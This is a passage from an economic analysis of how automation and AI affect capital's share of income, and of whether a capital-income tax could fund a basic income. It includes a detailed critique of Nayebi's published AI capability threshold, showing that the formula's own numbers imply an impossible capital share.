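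In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ at 0.3 and try 0.1 and 0.5 as alternatives. The three studies are consistent with 0.3 but don't establish it. If the ceiling is 0.7, the true figure could be 0.6 or 0.2, and the meta-analysis's estimate of 0.3 depends heavily on the corrections. The evidence does support a value below one fairly well.

Revenue depends heavily on the exact value of the elasticity. In the table, capital starts with a third of output, so a capture rate of one third raises 11.1% of output, just enough for the basic income. Machines then become four times as productive, while the capital stock, the workforce and the automated share stay the same.

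| Elasticity between tasks | Capital's share afterwards | Revenue at one-third capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 10.0% |

At an elasticity of 0.9, the tax raises slightly less than the basic income costs, and at 0.3 it raises almost nothing. A fourfold improvement in machines relative to workers is plausible. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6% a year more than workers have at theirs, and at that pace a fourfold improvement takes about 39 years.

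### Evidence on AI and computers

Luduvice and Pinheiro give an estimate of 0.89 for AI itself. They used the generalised method of moments, which chooses a model's parameters so that the model reproduces selected features of the data, here including labour's share and the pay of skilled relative to unskilled workers. Their estimate isn't a measure of $\sigma$ either, and AI has a weight of only about 2.4% in their production function.

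The elasticity alone can't explain the growth of AI capital in their data. The quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year, and the stock of AI capital grew 42-fold between 2018 and 2024, from $15 billion to $625 billion at constant prices. If the price fell at its average pace over those six years, it ended at about 15% of its starting level. With an elasticity of 0.89 and nothing else changing, cheaper hardware would have raised the stock about fivefold. Most of the increase must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is that firms found more uses for AI. The value of the stock rose about sixfold despite the falling price, so the tax base grew in these early years of the technology.

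The elasticity may also change as a technology spreads. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the money a firm must spend on training or fine-tuning a model before it can automate a task, which makes AI profitable first where the task is done on a large scale. The paper calibrates its economic model to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and assumes that computing costs keep falling. It projects that 23% of US firms will use the technology by 2035 and that output will be about 7% higher by 2075. Wages rise throughout, but labour's share falls at first and later recovers, because labour and AI become harder to substitute for each other as automation deepens. The base of a tax on capital income would therefore grow relative to output at first and later shrink.

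The record for computers is longer. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This fits an elasticity below one, but the fall is small for an elasticity of 0.3. Suppose computing became a thousand times cheaper over the period. If the same tasks had been automated throughout, computers' share would have fallen by a factor of about 126, to 0.03%. To end at 3.0%, computers would have had to spread to nearly 90 times as many tasks. The share would also have ended at 3.0% with an elasticity of about 0.95 and no spread to new tasks. The data on computers' share can't distinguish these explanations.

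Everyday experience suggests that automation has spread to many new tasks. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, note that rich countries have kept investing heavily in computing equipment even as it became cheap. (This is Benjamin Jones, who also wrote the growth chapter with Aghion; Tonetti's co-author is Charles Jones.) They attribute this to computers taking over one task after another, such as search and the control of machines. If so, the investment record is compatible with an elasticity well below one, and the tax base has held up only because automation kept spreading to new tasks.

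### A path on which capital keeps a third

Aghion and colleagues work out a case in which automation never stops and machines end up doing nearly everything, yet capital's share stays far below 100%. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction $\theta$ of the tasks that people still do. If people do half of all tasks and $\theta$ is 2%, machines take over 1% of all tasks this year and slightly less next year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it.

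As workers crowd into the remaining tasks, the multiplier on labour, $(1-\beta)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$, grows at the steady rate $\theta/(1-\sigma)$. In the long run, output per worker grows at the same rate. With the workforce constant, the fixed saving rate gives a capital-output ratio of $s/(g_Y+\delta)$. Once $\beta$ is close to one, and with machine productivity held at one, the quantity formula reduces to

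$$s_K = \left(\frac{s}{g_Y+\delta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}.$$

Suppose the economy invests a share $s = 20\%$ of its output and loses $\delta = 5\%$ of its capital each year, and the elasticity is 0.5. The exponent is then minus one, and capital's share is $(g_Y+\delta)/s$, where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of output. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 2% a year and capital's share settles at $0.07/0.20$, or 35%.

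| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth of output | Capital-output ratio | Capital's share | Revenue at one-third capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 3.3 | 30% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.9 | 35% | 11.7% |
| 2% | 4% | 2.2 | 45% | 15.0% |
| 4% | 8% | 1.5 | 65% | 21.7% |
| 7.5% | 15% | 1.0 | 100% | 33.3% |

On this path, Amodei is right that faster automation brings both faster growth and a larger tax base. This happens because capital accumulation can't keep up with the number of tasks machines have to cover. If automation exceeds 7.5% a year in this example, there is no steady path and capital's share goes to one, a limit that Aghion and colleagues credit to Restrepo.

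But the figure of one third comes from the numbers chosen, not from the structure of the model. With an elasticity of 0.3 and growth still at 2%, the same formula gives capital about 9% of output, and the tax raises 3%.

Another weakness of the path, which Aghion and colleagues concede, is that automation has to be the only kind of technical progress, so machines never get better at the tasks they already do. If machines also improve at those tasks by 2% a year, then at an elasticity of 0.5 capital's share halves roughly every 35 years once $\beta$ is close to one. Aghion and colleagues tried to fix this in two simulations. In one, automation proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years, and growth keeps accelerating. In the other, thirty-year spells of automation alternate with thirty-year spells in which machines improve slowly but take over no new tasks.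 This produces periods with a high capital share and slow growth, which they think superficially resemble the recent United States.

### The balance between better machines and more automation

Jones and Liu build the improvement of machines into the model from the start. They measure machine productivity in units that make the arithmetic easy. In these units a machine with productivity $z$ at some task gives that task a share of $1/z$ in GDP, so if $\hat{Z}$ is the average over all automated tasks,

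$$s_K = \frac{\beta}{\hat{Z}}.$$

If 60% of tasks are automated and average productivity, $\hat{Z}$, is 2, capital receives 30% of output. If automation rises to 72% and $\hat{Z}$ to 2.4, the share is still 30%. These figures come from the price formula with the cost of capital held fixed, where $\hat{Z}$ is ordinary machine productivity raised to the power $1-\sigma$. At an elasticity $\sigma$ of 0.5, machines have to become four times as productive for $\hat{Z}$ to double. Jones and Liu call the contest between automation and rising machine productivity a "tug of war".

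Dividing by $\hat{Z}$ works because Jones and Liu assume that firms make capital out of ordinary output at a constant cost and use it up completely within the period. In their baseline model, everything capital earns therefore goes to replacing it, so a tax on net capital income would raise nothing, whatever capital's share.

Their set-up also shows where capital's share settles if both kinds of progress continue. Let machine productivity in ordinary units grow at a rate $m$. Spending on each automated task then shrinks by $(1-\sigma)m$ a year relative to output, and capital's share would shrink with it. Meanwhile machines take over a fraction $\theta$ of the human tasks. If firms automate a task at the moment when machine and worker cost the same, the task brings its whole share of spending with it, and capital gains a fraction $\theta$ of labour's share. Capital's share is stable when the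 gain equals the loss:

$$\theta(1-s_K) = (1-\sigma)\,m\,s_K, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_K = \frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\sigma)m}.$$

Jones and Tonetti supply numbers for it. To measure automation, they had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list each industry's essential tasks and judge the decade in which machines took over each one. By this measure, machines in US private business have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. The table sets $\sigma$ at 0.3. It uses the gap between machines and workers as $m$ because Jones and Tonetti find that workers hardly improve at individual tasks.

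| Case | Remaining tasks automated each year | Improvement of machines | Capital's share settles at | Revenue at one-third capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6% | 40% | 13.4% |
| Machines improve twice as fast | 1.7% | 7.2% | 25% | 8.4% |
| Automation twice as fast | 3.4% | 3.6% | 57% | 19.1% |
| The computer industry, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 39% | 12.9% |

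The 40% in the top row is close to capital's actual 42% share in 2023, partly because Jones and Tonetti infer the 3.6% from the same income data. In the bottom row, where everything progresses as fast as computers, the economy would grow far more quickly, but capital's share would be about the same as today because both kinds of progress would speed up together. A basic income set at a fixed percentage of GDP would be no easier to fund in that economy, while one with fixed purchasing power would soon be trivial to fund. For capital's share to reach the 33% that the 11% yardstick requires, $\theta$ must be at least half of $(1-\sigma)m$, which for private business means automating 1.3% of the remaining tasks a year.

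Jones and Tonetti also consider what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had improved as they actually did. By 2023, capital's share of private business income would have been essentially zero. Productivity growth in private business (growth in output beyond what extra capital and labour explain) would have been at least 87% lower over that period. In car manufacturing, if automation had stopped in 1987, capital's share thirty years later would have been at most 16%, compared with the actual 52%.

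The estimate depends heavily on the AI tool's judgement of what counts as automated. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the minimum gap between the progress of machines and workers would drop from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. The loss of growth also depends on the elasticity, and is at least 57% of productivity growth when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Still, if Jones and Tonetti are even roughly right, seventy years of better machines without further automation would have eliminated most of the base of a capital-income tax.

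### Three ways automation could end

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti let economic incentives drive automation and run the model forward. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and so new ideas come faster. The outcome depends almost entirely on the last few tasks.

If some tasks always need people, as 3% do in the simulation, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero. Machines become so productive at everything else that the economy spends almost nothing on machine work, and workers collect nearly all income for doing the remaining 3%. Growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, 0.5% a year. If machines can do every task after a finite time, capital's share rises to 100% and growth explodes. In an intermediate case, every task is eventually automated, but there is always some task left for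 people. The automated share of tasks then approaches 100%, and capital's share stays near its present level.

In the middle case, capital's share settles at $1/\big(\mu(1-\sigma)\big)$, where $\mu$ measures how quickly machines lose their edge as tasks get harder for them. Jones and Tonetti put $\mu$ at 3.46 and report a share of 0.36. The formula gives 0.41 at their stated $\sigma$ of 0.3, and 0.36 at a $\sigma$ of 0.2. The lower value may come from another version of the model, since Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, gives the elasticity as 0.2. Charts in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides for a talk in May, mark capital's share at 38.2%. At a capture rate of one third, these shares would yield revenue of 12% to 14% of output, only a little above the 11% yardstick.

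The case in which people keep a few tasks is the hardest to believe at first, so Jones and Tonetti offer a simpler exercise. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at all the cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two thirds of the economy would still limit it. AI would earn nothing, because its work would be free.

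The exercise stops there, but the shares follow from it. If other workers and existing capital split the rest of income equally, each one's share would rise from a third to a half, and AI would earn nothing. Owners of factories, buildings and land would gain because their contribution had become relatively scarce. If the displaced cognitive workers all moved into the remaining human jobs, doubling the labour there, capital's share would rise to 83% until more capital was built. Under perfect competition, a tax aimed only at AI companies, one of Amodei's two proposals, would miss all of this gain, while a tax on capital income in general would cover it.

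How soon growth accelerates matters as much for policy as where the economy ends up. When Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model to private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a treasury could not tell from GDP which path the economy was on. When they calibrate it to the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In a faster version of this case in Jones's May slides, growth reaches 13%.

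Bayesian Investor thinks even that is too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The disagreement is more about robots than about the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people around 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, arguing that AI systems now learn in a general way and that the rest is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. The data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of recent AI. This is a fair criticism of the slow calibration but a weaker one of the computer calibration, which was designed to represent a break with the past.

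In *Data-Driven Automation*, by contrast, capital's share tends to one in the long run whether tasks are hard or easy to substitute. The difference from Jones and Tonetti's middle case shows that the result depends heavily on how each model represents progress at the hardest tasks, and there is little evidence about that progress.

### When no task needs people

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the approach to full automation more closely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can handle increasingly complex tasks over time. Some tasks always remain for people if the complexity of human work has no upper limit, but if it has one, because a human brain can only do so much computing,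 automation reaches the last task on a definite date.

Labour loses its advantage before that date. In their model, a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally good at an automated task, and the wage is above the return on capital only while people are scarce relative to the tasks reserved for them. That ends when the automated share reaches

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{K}{K+L},$$

which is the ceiling on automation from the previous section, with machine productivity equal to one. Past this point, some people work alongside machines on automated tasks, and both earn the same. The elasticity between tasks does not appear in the formula. A low elasticity delays nothing. What it changes is how abruptly the tax base grows on the way there.

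Korinek and Suh illustrate this with ten units of capital for each unit of labour and an elasticity of only 0.2. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines do 91%. Over the same stretch, capital's share rises from 22% to 91%. Revenue from a tax that takes a third of capital income rises from 7% of output to 30%, passing the 11% mark when machines do about 85% of tasks. The tax base in this economy would stay small for decades and then become very large within a few percentage points of automation, just as wages collapsed.

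Beyond the threshold, output is

$$Y = A(K+L),$$

where $A$ is general productivity. The elasticity has dropped out of the production function. It mattered only because some tasks were reserved for people, so that cheap machine work piled up against scarce human work. When machines can do any task, an economy short of one kind of work just moves machines there, and no task gets dear relative to another. One more machine adds exactly as much as one more worker, however badly the economy needs every task. Capital's share is now $K/(K+L)$. With ten units of capital per worker it is 91%, and with a hundred it is 99%. Wages don't go to zero in this model. They stay at $A$ while capital piles up, so labour's share vanishes although each worker still earns something.

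Bayesian Investor makes the same point about Jones and Tonetti's model, where the elasticity "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labor". This is true of the split between capital and labour, but if energy, minerals or land become the bottleneck instead, a low elasticity sends income to whoever owns them. Korinek and Suh find that such fixed resources can stop growth and worsen the outlook for wages. The income would still go to owners rather than workers, so a broad capital-income tax would reach it, but a tax on machine makers' profits would not.

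Society might also choose to keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do all work. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, that returns the economy to the case where capital's share falls to zero if machines improve without limit. So a law requiring human judges and carers could, in the very long run, determine whether almost all or almost none of income is taxable as capital income, and how many people need the basic income.

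Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, as on Aghion and colleagues' path, and output and wages rise at about the pace of the past century. In the second and third, all tasks are automated within 20 years and within 5, output grows about ten times as fast, and wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages fall sharply, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. A tax on capital income might be needed most in this fourth scenario, and for a limited time, because its base grows when wages fall and shrinks as they recover.

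### Where the United States is now

Capital's share of US income seems to have stayed roughly level for a long time after 1950 and then risen. Jones and Tonetti calculated capital's share of private business income from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The last two columns below apply the balance between better machines and more automation to their figures. "Erosion" is the yearly rate at which capital's share would have shrunk without new automation, and each rate covers the period up to the year in its row.

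| Year | Automated share | Capital's share | Remaining tasks automated each year | Erosion each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% | | |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

The share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to nearly three quarters between 1950 and 2000, but capital's share of income hardly moved. Zeira's simplest model, in which the two shares are equal, could not produce that pattern, and neither could a model in which machines improve but no tasks are automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead attribute stable shares to the creation of new tasks for people.

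After 2000, capital's share rose by nine points although automation did not speed up. By this reckoning, it rose because improvements in machines eroded it only half as fast as before. Jones and Liu describe how labour's share falls and growth slows at the same time when machines improve more slowly at the tasks they already do. If automation and the erosion of capital's share both continued at their post-2000 rates, capital's share would drift towards 49%, and a one-third capture rate would raise 16% of output. Jones and Tonetti's middle case, which rests on the longer record, puts capital's share near 36%.

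I would not lean on either number very hard, and neither should a budget office.

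## A published threshold for an AI-funded basic income, checked

In 2025 Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a formula for when AI could fund a basic income in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*. The AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society accepted a revised version, *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, in 2026, and the AI+Wellbeing Institute has built a public calculator on the formula. The main result is that AI must become five to six times as productive as existing automation. But at Nayebi's own numbers, the owners of capital would have to receive 190% of everything the economy produces.

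### The formula

The model is the task model of Aghion and colleagues, with an elasticity below one, a fixed saving rate and a fixed automated share. No new tasks appear, which Nayebi regards as a worst case. The one addition is a capability parameter, $\gamma$, which equals one for the automation that existed before AI. In this report's symbols, output is

$$Y = A\left[(\gamma\beta)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

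where $A$ is general productivity. Capability multiplies the automated share $\beta$, so it sits in a different place from the machine productivity $Z$ of earlier sections, which multiplied capital. Capital's share of output is then

$$s_K = (\gamma\beta)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(A \times \frac{K}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}.$$

The state captures a fraction $\tau$ of this income but loses a fraction $c$ of it to the costs of running, training and supervising AI systems. (Nayebi calls the income "rent", although it includes the ordinary return on capital.) The basic income is affordable when $b = \tau(1-c)\,s_K$. Solving for $\gamma$ gives the threshold:

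$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(A \times \frac{K}{Y}\right)^{1-\sigma}\left(\frac{b}{\tau(1-c)}\right)^{\sigma}.$$

Nayebi takes the inputs mostly from American data.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer share, $b$ | 11% | $12,000 a year for each US adult |
| Capture rate, $\tau$ | 14.5% | effective federal tax rates of large US companies |
| Operating costs, $c$ | 60% | an estimate of OpenAI's gross margin, about 40% |
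| Automated share, $\beta$ | 42% | employers' forecast of the business tasks machines will do by 2027 |
| Elasticity, $\sigma$ | 0.66 | midpoint of published US estimates, 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Saving rate | 22% | US investment as a share of GDP |
| Depreciation | 5.6% a year | wear on US private fixed assets |
| Growth | 1.1% a year | a Congressional Budget Office projection of productivity |
| General productivity, $A$ | 1.068 | a US productivity index set to 1 in 2017 |

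The last four inputs, apart from $A$, fix the long-run capital-output ratio at $0.22/0.067$, or about 3.28. The threshold is therefore

$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{1}{0.42} \times (1.068 \times 3.28)^{0.34} \times \left(\frac{0.11}{0.145 \times 0.40}\right)^{0.66} = 2.38 \times 1.53 \times 1.53 \approx 5.6.$$

Raising the capture rate to one third changes only the last factor, from 1.53 to 0.88, and lowers the threshold to 3.2. Nayebi describes this as halving the threshold, but it falls by 42%.

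Nayebi dates the threshold by setting $\gamma = 1$ for AI in 2025 and doubling it at various rates. If it doubled every year, it would pass the threshold by about 2028; every two years, by 2031; every five years, by 2038; and every ten years, by 2052. The rates come from different measurements. The evaluator METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and by November 2026 its estimate was about 3.6 months. Chips were doubling in speed every 2.3 years. Nayebi derives a doubling time of about nine years from growth in computing power and a published relation between computing power and a language model's error. None of these measures $\gamma$, which Nayebi describes as how much an automated task yields per unit of capital.

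### The capital share behind the threshold

The fraction inside the last bracket of the formula, $b/\big(\tau(1-c)\big)$, is capital's share of output at the threshold, $s_K$. At Nayebi's main calibration it is $0.11/0.058$, or 190%. Capital and labour together receive 100% of output, so labour's share would have to be minus 90%. Changing the elasticity or the saving rate would not fix this, because neither appears in the fraction.

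With operating costs at 60%, the state keeps 40 cents of each dollar it captures. Even if capital earned all of output, the capture rate would have to be at least $0.11/0.40$, or 27.5%. The formula for capital's share also gives a share above 100% for any capability above about 3.6. The table shows the test results for the capture rates and operating costs that Nayebi considers, with one lower capture rate added at the top.

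| Capture rate | Operating costs | Threshold $\gamma^{*}$ | Capital's share it implies | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 60% | 7.6 | 306% | no |
| 14.5% | 50% | 4.8 | 152% | no |
| 14.5% | 60% | 5.6 | 190% | no |
| 14.5% | 75% | 7.6 | 303% | no |
| one third | 50% | 2.8 | 66% | yes |
| one third | 60% | 3.2 | 83% | yes |
| one third | 75% | 4.4 | 132% | no |
| 50% | 60% | 2.5 | 55% | yes |
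| 100% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% | yes |

Every row at today's capture rate requires an impossible level of AI, so the dates on which AI would reach those levels fail too. The result at one-third capture passes, but it describes an economy in which labour earns 17% of output.

The paper also compares countries. It finds that, of two economies that differ only in public ownership, the one with the larger public stake reaches the threshold first. This follows from the formula, but it only helps if at least one of them can reach the threshold. The headline corporate tax rate is 9% in the United Arab Emirates, 17% in Singapore, 20.6% in Sweden, 21% in the United States (federal tax only) and 22% in Norway. If each country captured capital income at its headline rate and otherwise matched Nayebi's assumptions for the United States, none of the five would reach the threshold. Japan, at roughly 30%, would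 reach it with a capital share of about 92%. Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi also have large public investment funds, so their true capture rates may be higher than their corporate tax rates. This matters more for them than anything in the formula about AI.

The problem does not show up in the proof because the proof fixes the capital-output ratio separately from the production function. Nayebi assumes that output grows at 1.1% a year, shows that saving then brings the ratio to 3.28, and inserts this into the formula for capital's share. The derivation includes no check that labour's share stays above zero. Such a check would show that the production function rules out the main result. At $\gamma = 5.6$, a dollar of capital yields at most 8.8 cents of output a year, however much labour works with it. Saving 22% of that replaces 1.9 cents of capital, while 5.6 cents wear out. The capital stock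 would shrink instead of settling at 3.28 years of output.

### Capability that lowers output

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, half of all tasks are automated, and the economy has one unit each of capital and labour. With $A$ at one, the production function is

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{(\gamma\beta)^2}{K} + \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{L}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the right side is $0.25 + 0.25$, so output is 2 and capital gets half. Doubling capability changes the right side to $1 + 0.25$. Output falls to 0.8 and capital's share rises to 80%, but capital's total income falls from 1 to 0.64, and the wage falls from 1 to 0.16. If machines had instead become twice as productive in the ordinary sense, the right side would be $0.125 + 0.25$. Output would rise to 2.67, capital's share would fall to 33%, and the wage would rise to 1.78.

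Capability has this effect because it widens the block of automated tasks without adding any capital or freeing any labour. If a builder's houses each take five jobs done by machine and five done by hand, doubling $\gamma$ is like changing the plans so that each house takes ten machine jobs and still takes five by hand, with the same machines and crew. The builder finishes fewer houses, and because machine work is now the scarce input, a larger share of the price goes to the machines' owners.

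Real automation also takes tasks away from workers. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, output rises because labour is then concentrated on fewer tasks. Nayebi's parameter leaves out this effect.

The parameter can be translated into ordinary machine productivity. Rearranging the production function shows that a capability of $\gamma$ does exactly what a machine productivity of

$$Z = \gamma^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

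would do. At $\sigma = 0.66$ the exponent is about $-2.9$, so AI that is "5.6 times as capable" has the same effect as machines 156 times worse. The 3.2 threshold corresponds to machines 31 times worse. The paper contains a hint of this. Nayebi notes that, for output to stay on its trend while capability grows, capital must grow by the growth factor of capability raised to the power $1/(1-\sigma)$. By that condition every doubling of capability calls for 7.7 times as much capital, just to produce the same output.

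### The reason Nayebi gives

Nayebi rejects the ordinary approach of multiplying capital by $\gamma$ because, with an elasticity below one, the boost would enter the formula raised to a negative power and "shrink toward zero". Nayebi therefore chose where to put capability so that increasing it would make the automated term larger.

The algebra is right, but the inference is wrong. When $\sigma$ is below one, the bracket is raised to a negative power, so a smaller term inside it means more output. In the example, ordinary progress halves the machine term from 0.25 to 0.125, and output rises by a third. The shrinking term means that machine work has stopped holding the economy back. Further progress still raises output, but by less and less, which is the Baumol effect that Nayebi sets out to capture.

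In Nayebi's formula, capital's share of GDP rises with $\gamma^{1.52}$, so each doubling of capability multiplies it by 2.9, with no ceiling, even at 100%. This contradicts Nayebi's argument that the Baumol effect makes the automated tasks' share of GDP level off as AI improves. Nayebi's proof relies on the share always rising, since otherwise a single threshold would not exist.

There seems to be no published criticism of the formula yet. But Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach the opposite result for the same kind of economy without citing Nayebi. In their model, AI can fully automate some essential tasks and people must do the others. Workers move into the human tasks, AI grows much faster than the supply of human thought, and AI's share of income rises at first and then tends to zero. They treat AI software separately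 from physical capital such as robots and data centres, whose share settles somewhere between zero and one. A tax on all capital income could therefore still raise revenue. But Nayebi's threshold depends on better AI enlarging the income a state could capture from AI, and in this model better AI does not do that by itself.

Even if it is right to combine software and hardware, as Nayebi's model does, the answer depends on which parameter represents progress. The next table keeps Nayebi's calibration, including the long-run capital-output ratio of 3.28, but leaves out the deduction for operating costs. It compares the 3.2 threshold with two other kinds of progress: machines that become 3.2 times as productive in the ordinary sense, and automation that spreads from 42% to 74% of tasks. Output includes the effect of the long-run change in the capital stock.

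| Economy | Capital's share | Output (start = 100) | Revenue at one-third capture, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14% | 100 | 4.7% |
| Capability $\gamma$ rises to 3.2 | 83% | 5 | 27.5% |
| Machines 3.2 times as productive | 8% | 115 | 2.6% |
| Automation spreads to 74% of tasks | 33% | 630 | 11.0% |

At Nayebi's threshold, the economy has shrunk by 95%. The tax would raise 27.5% of GDP, up from 4.7% at the start, but total revenue would fall from 4.7 to about 1.4, with initial GDP set at 100. The tax could fund a basic income of 11% of GDP, but that income would buy only what about $550 a year buys today. In the paper, the 11% stands for a payment of about $12,000, so the formula fails by the paper's own standard even where capital's share is below 100%.

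### What the inputs do to the result

Much of the error in the threshold comes from the 60% deduction for operating costs. Nayebi infers it from reports that OpenAI spends about 60% of its revenue on delivering its services. But in both the model and national accounts, capital's share is a share of output after firms have paid for electricity and other supplies, and wages are in labour's share, so capital income already excludes these costs. A large part of what an AI company spends goes on renting computers, and that money is capital income for the owner of the data centre, who can be taxed on it. Taking 60% off capital income therefore either subtracts the same costs twice or leaves out income that can be taxed.

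The capture rate also supports removing the deduction. The 14.5% is the midpoint of the US Government Accountability Office's range of 13% to 16%, which measures tax as a share of profits, and companies report profits after subtracting their costs. Without the deduction, the threshold falls to about 3.0, and capital's share at the threshold is $0.11/0.145$, or 76%, which is possible but far above any share on record.

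Some deduction is still reasonable. Capital's gross share includes the cost of replacing worn-out machines, which at Nayebi's figures is $0.056 \times 3.28$, or 18% of output. That is about a quarter of capital's income when capital earns 76% of output. If the state paid for AI safety work out of the money it captured, that would also reduce the fund. Neither deduction comes close to 60% or depends on OpenAI's margins.

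The midpoint is a fair guess for large profitable companies, but it is based on old data. GAO's *Corporate Income Tax* (2022) explains that the range of 13% to 16% covers 2008 to 2012. For later years, it puts the average effective rate of large profitable corporations as high as 16% in 2014 and as low as 9% in 2018, after Congress cut the top statutory rate from 35% to 21%. *New Study*, a news release from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a US research group, gives a more recent average close to Nayebi's figure, 14.1% for 342 large companies that made a profit in every year from 2018 to 2022. That sample leaves out companies that had a loss in any of those years, which are the ones likely to carry losses forward and pay less tax.

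A harder problem is that the calibrated model does not match the present economy. Setting $\gamma = 1$ should describe the world before AI, but the formula then puts capital's share at 14%, whereas Jones and Tonetti measured 42% for US private business in 2023. The formula reaches 42% only at a capability of $\gamma = 2.1$, so part of the threshold only brings capital's share up to its current level, before AI has contributed anything.

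One likely cause is the automated share of 42%, which comes from a survey in which employers forecast how many business tasks machines would perform. Jones and Tonetti's estimate, which counts the tasks machines have taken over since well before computers, is 81%. If that figure replaces Nayebi's, capital's share at $\gamma = 1$ becomes 38%, close to the actual share. At one-third capture the state would collect 12.7% of output, and we would already have passed the threshold.

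The match may be partly luck. The elasticity matters as much, and Nayebi takes 0.66 from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which are probably too high for the elasticity between tasks. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the original calibration gives capital 0.3% of output before AI. The general productivity value of 1.068 is also a problem because it depends on an index set to 100 in 2017. Setting the index to 100 in 2024 instead would move the threshold from 5.6 to 5.4. The change is small, but the choice of base year should not affect the threshold.

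### Monopoly profits

Nayebi's second main finding is that market power makes a basic income easier to fund. If only a few firms supply AI, they can charge more than their costs, and the state can tax these profits on top of the ordinary return on capital. In the formula, the profits reduce the capital share required. Most of the change in the threshold occurs between one firm and about five, and beyond ten, an extra competitor hardly changes it.

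The profits in this calculation are far too large. In the standard model of competition that Nayebi uses, with $m$ equal firms and a price elasticity of demand $\varepsilon$, the profit margin on each sale is $1/(m\varepsilon)$. Nayebi sets $\varepsilon$ at one, so a monopolist's margin is 100%, and then treats the margin on AI sales as a fraction of GDP, so a monopoly in AI would earn pure profits equal to all of national output. Even then, the amounts don't add up, because at the main calibration the state still has to draw on income worth 190% of output, now made up of 100% from monopoly profit and 90% from capital.

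Suppose instead that AI companies' sales came to 5% of GDP and three equal firms shared the market. Their margin would be one third and their pure profits about 1.7% of GDP. At a capture rate of one third, those profits would add roughly 0.6% of GDP to revenue. The state might be able to tax them at a much higher rate without discouraging investment, which is a good reason to treat them separately, but they would not change the threshold much until AI sales made up a large part of the economy. The proposition is also inconsistent about how much of the pure profit the state takes. In the text, the government captures all of it, but the budget equation applies the ordinary capture rate and the 60% deduction.

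Nayebi does not recommend monopoly on these grounds, and warns that concentration brings dependence, exclusion and political power. In the revised paper, Nayebi advises governments that open AI markets to competition to strengthen their claim on profits at the same time, and this advice doesn't depend on the formula.

### What survives

The most useful part of the paper is its treatment of the capture rate. Raising that rate from 14.5% to one third multiplies revenue by 2.3 at any level of capital's share, whether AI improves quickly, slowly or not at all. Nayebi distinguishes the capture rate a state announces from the one it achieves. A tax that companies avoid by moving royalties or intellectual property abroad raises the announced rate but may do little for the achieved one. In the revised paper, Nayebi therefore recommends that large AI vendors disclose cloud payments, model royalties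 and related-company income before profits become hard to locate. He also counts public equity and fees on computing power as forms of capture, alongside taxes.

The formula for capital's share also survives if we change what it describes. Once $\gamma\beta$ stands for the automated share of tasks, it becomes the quantity formula of the task model, and the threshold becomes a condition on how far automation must spread:

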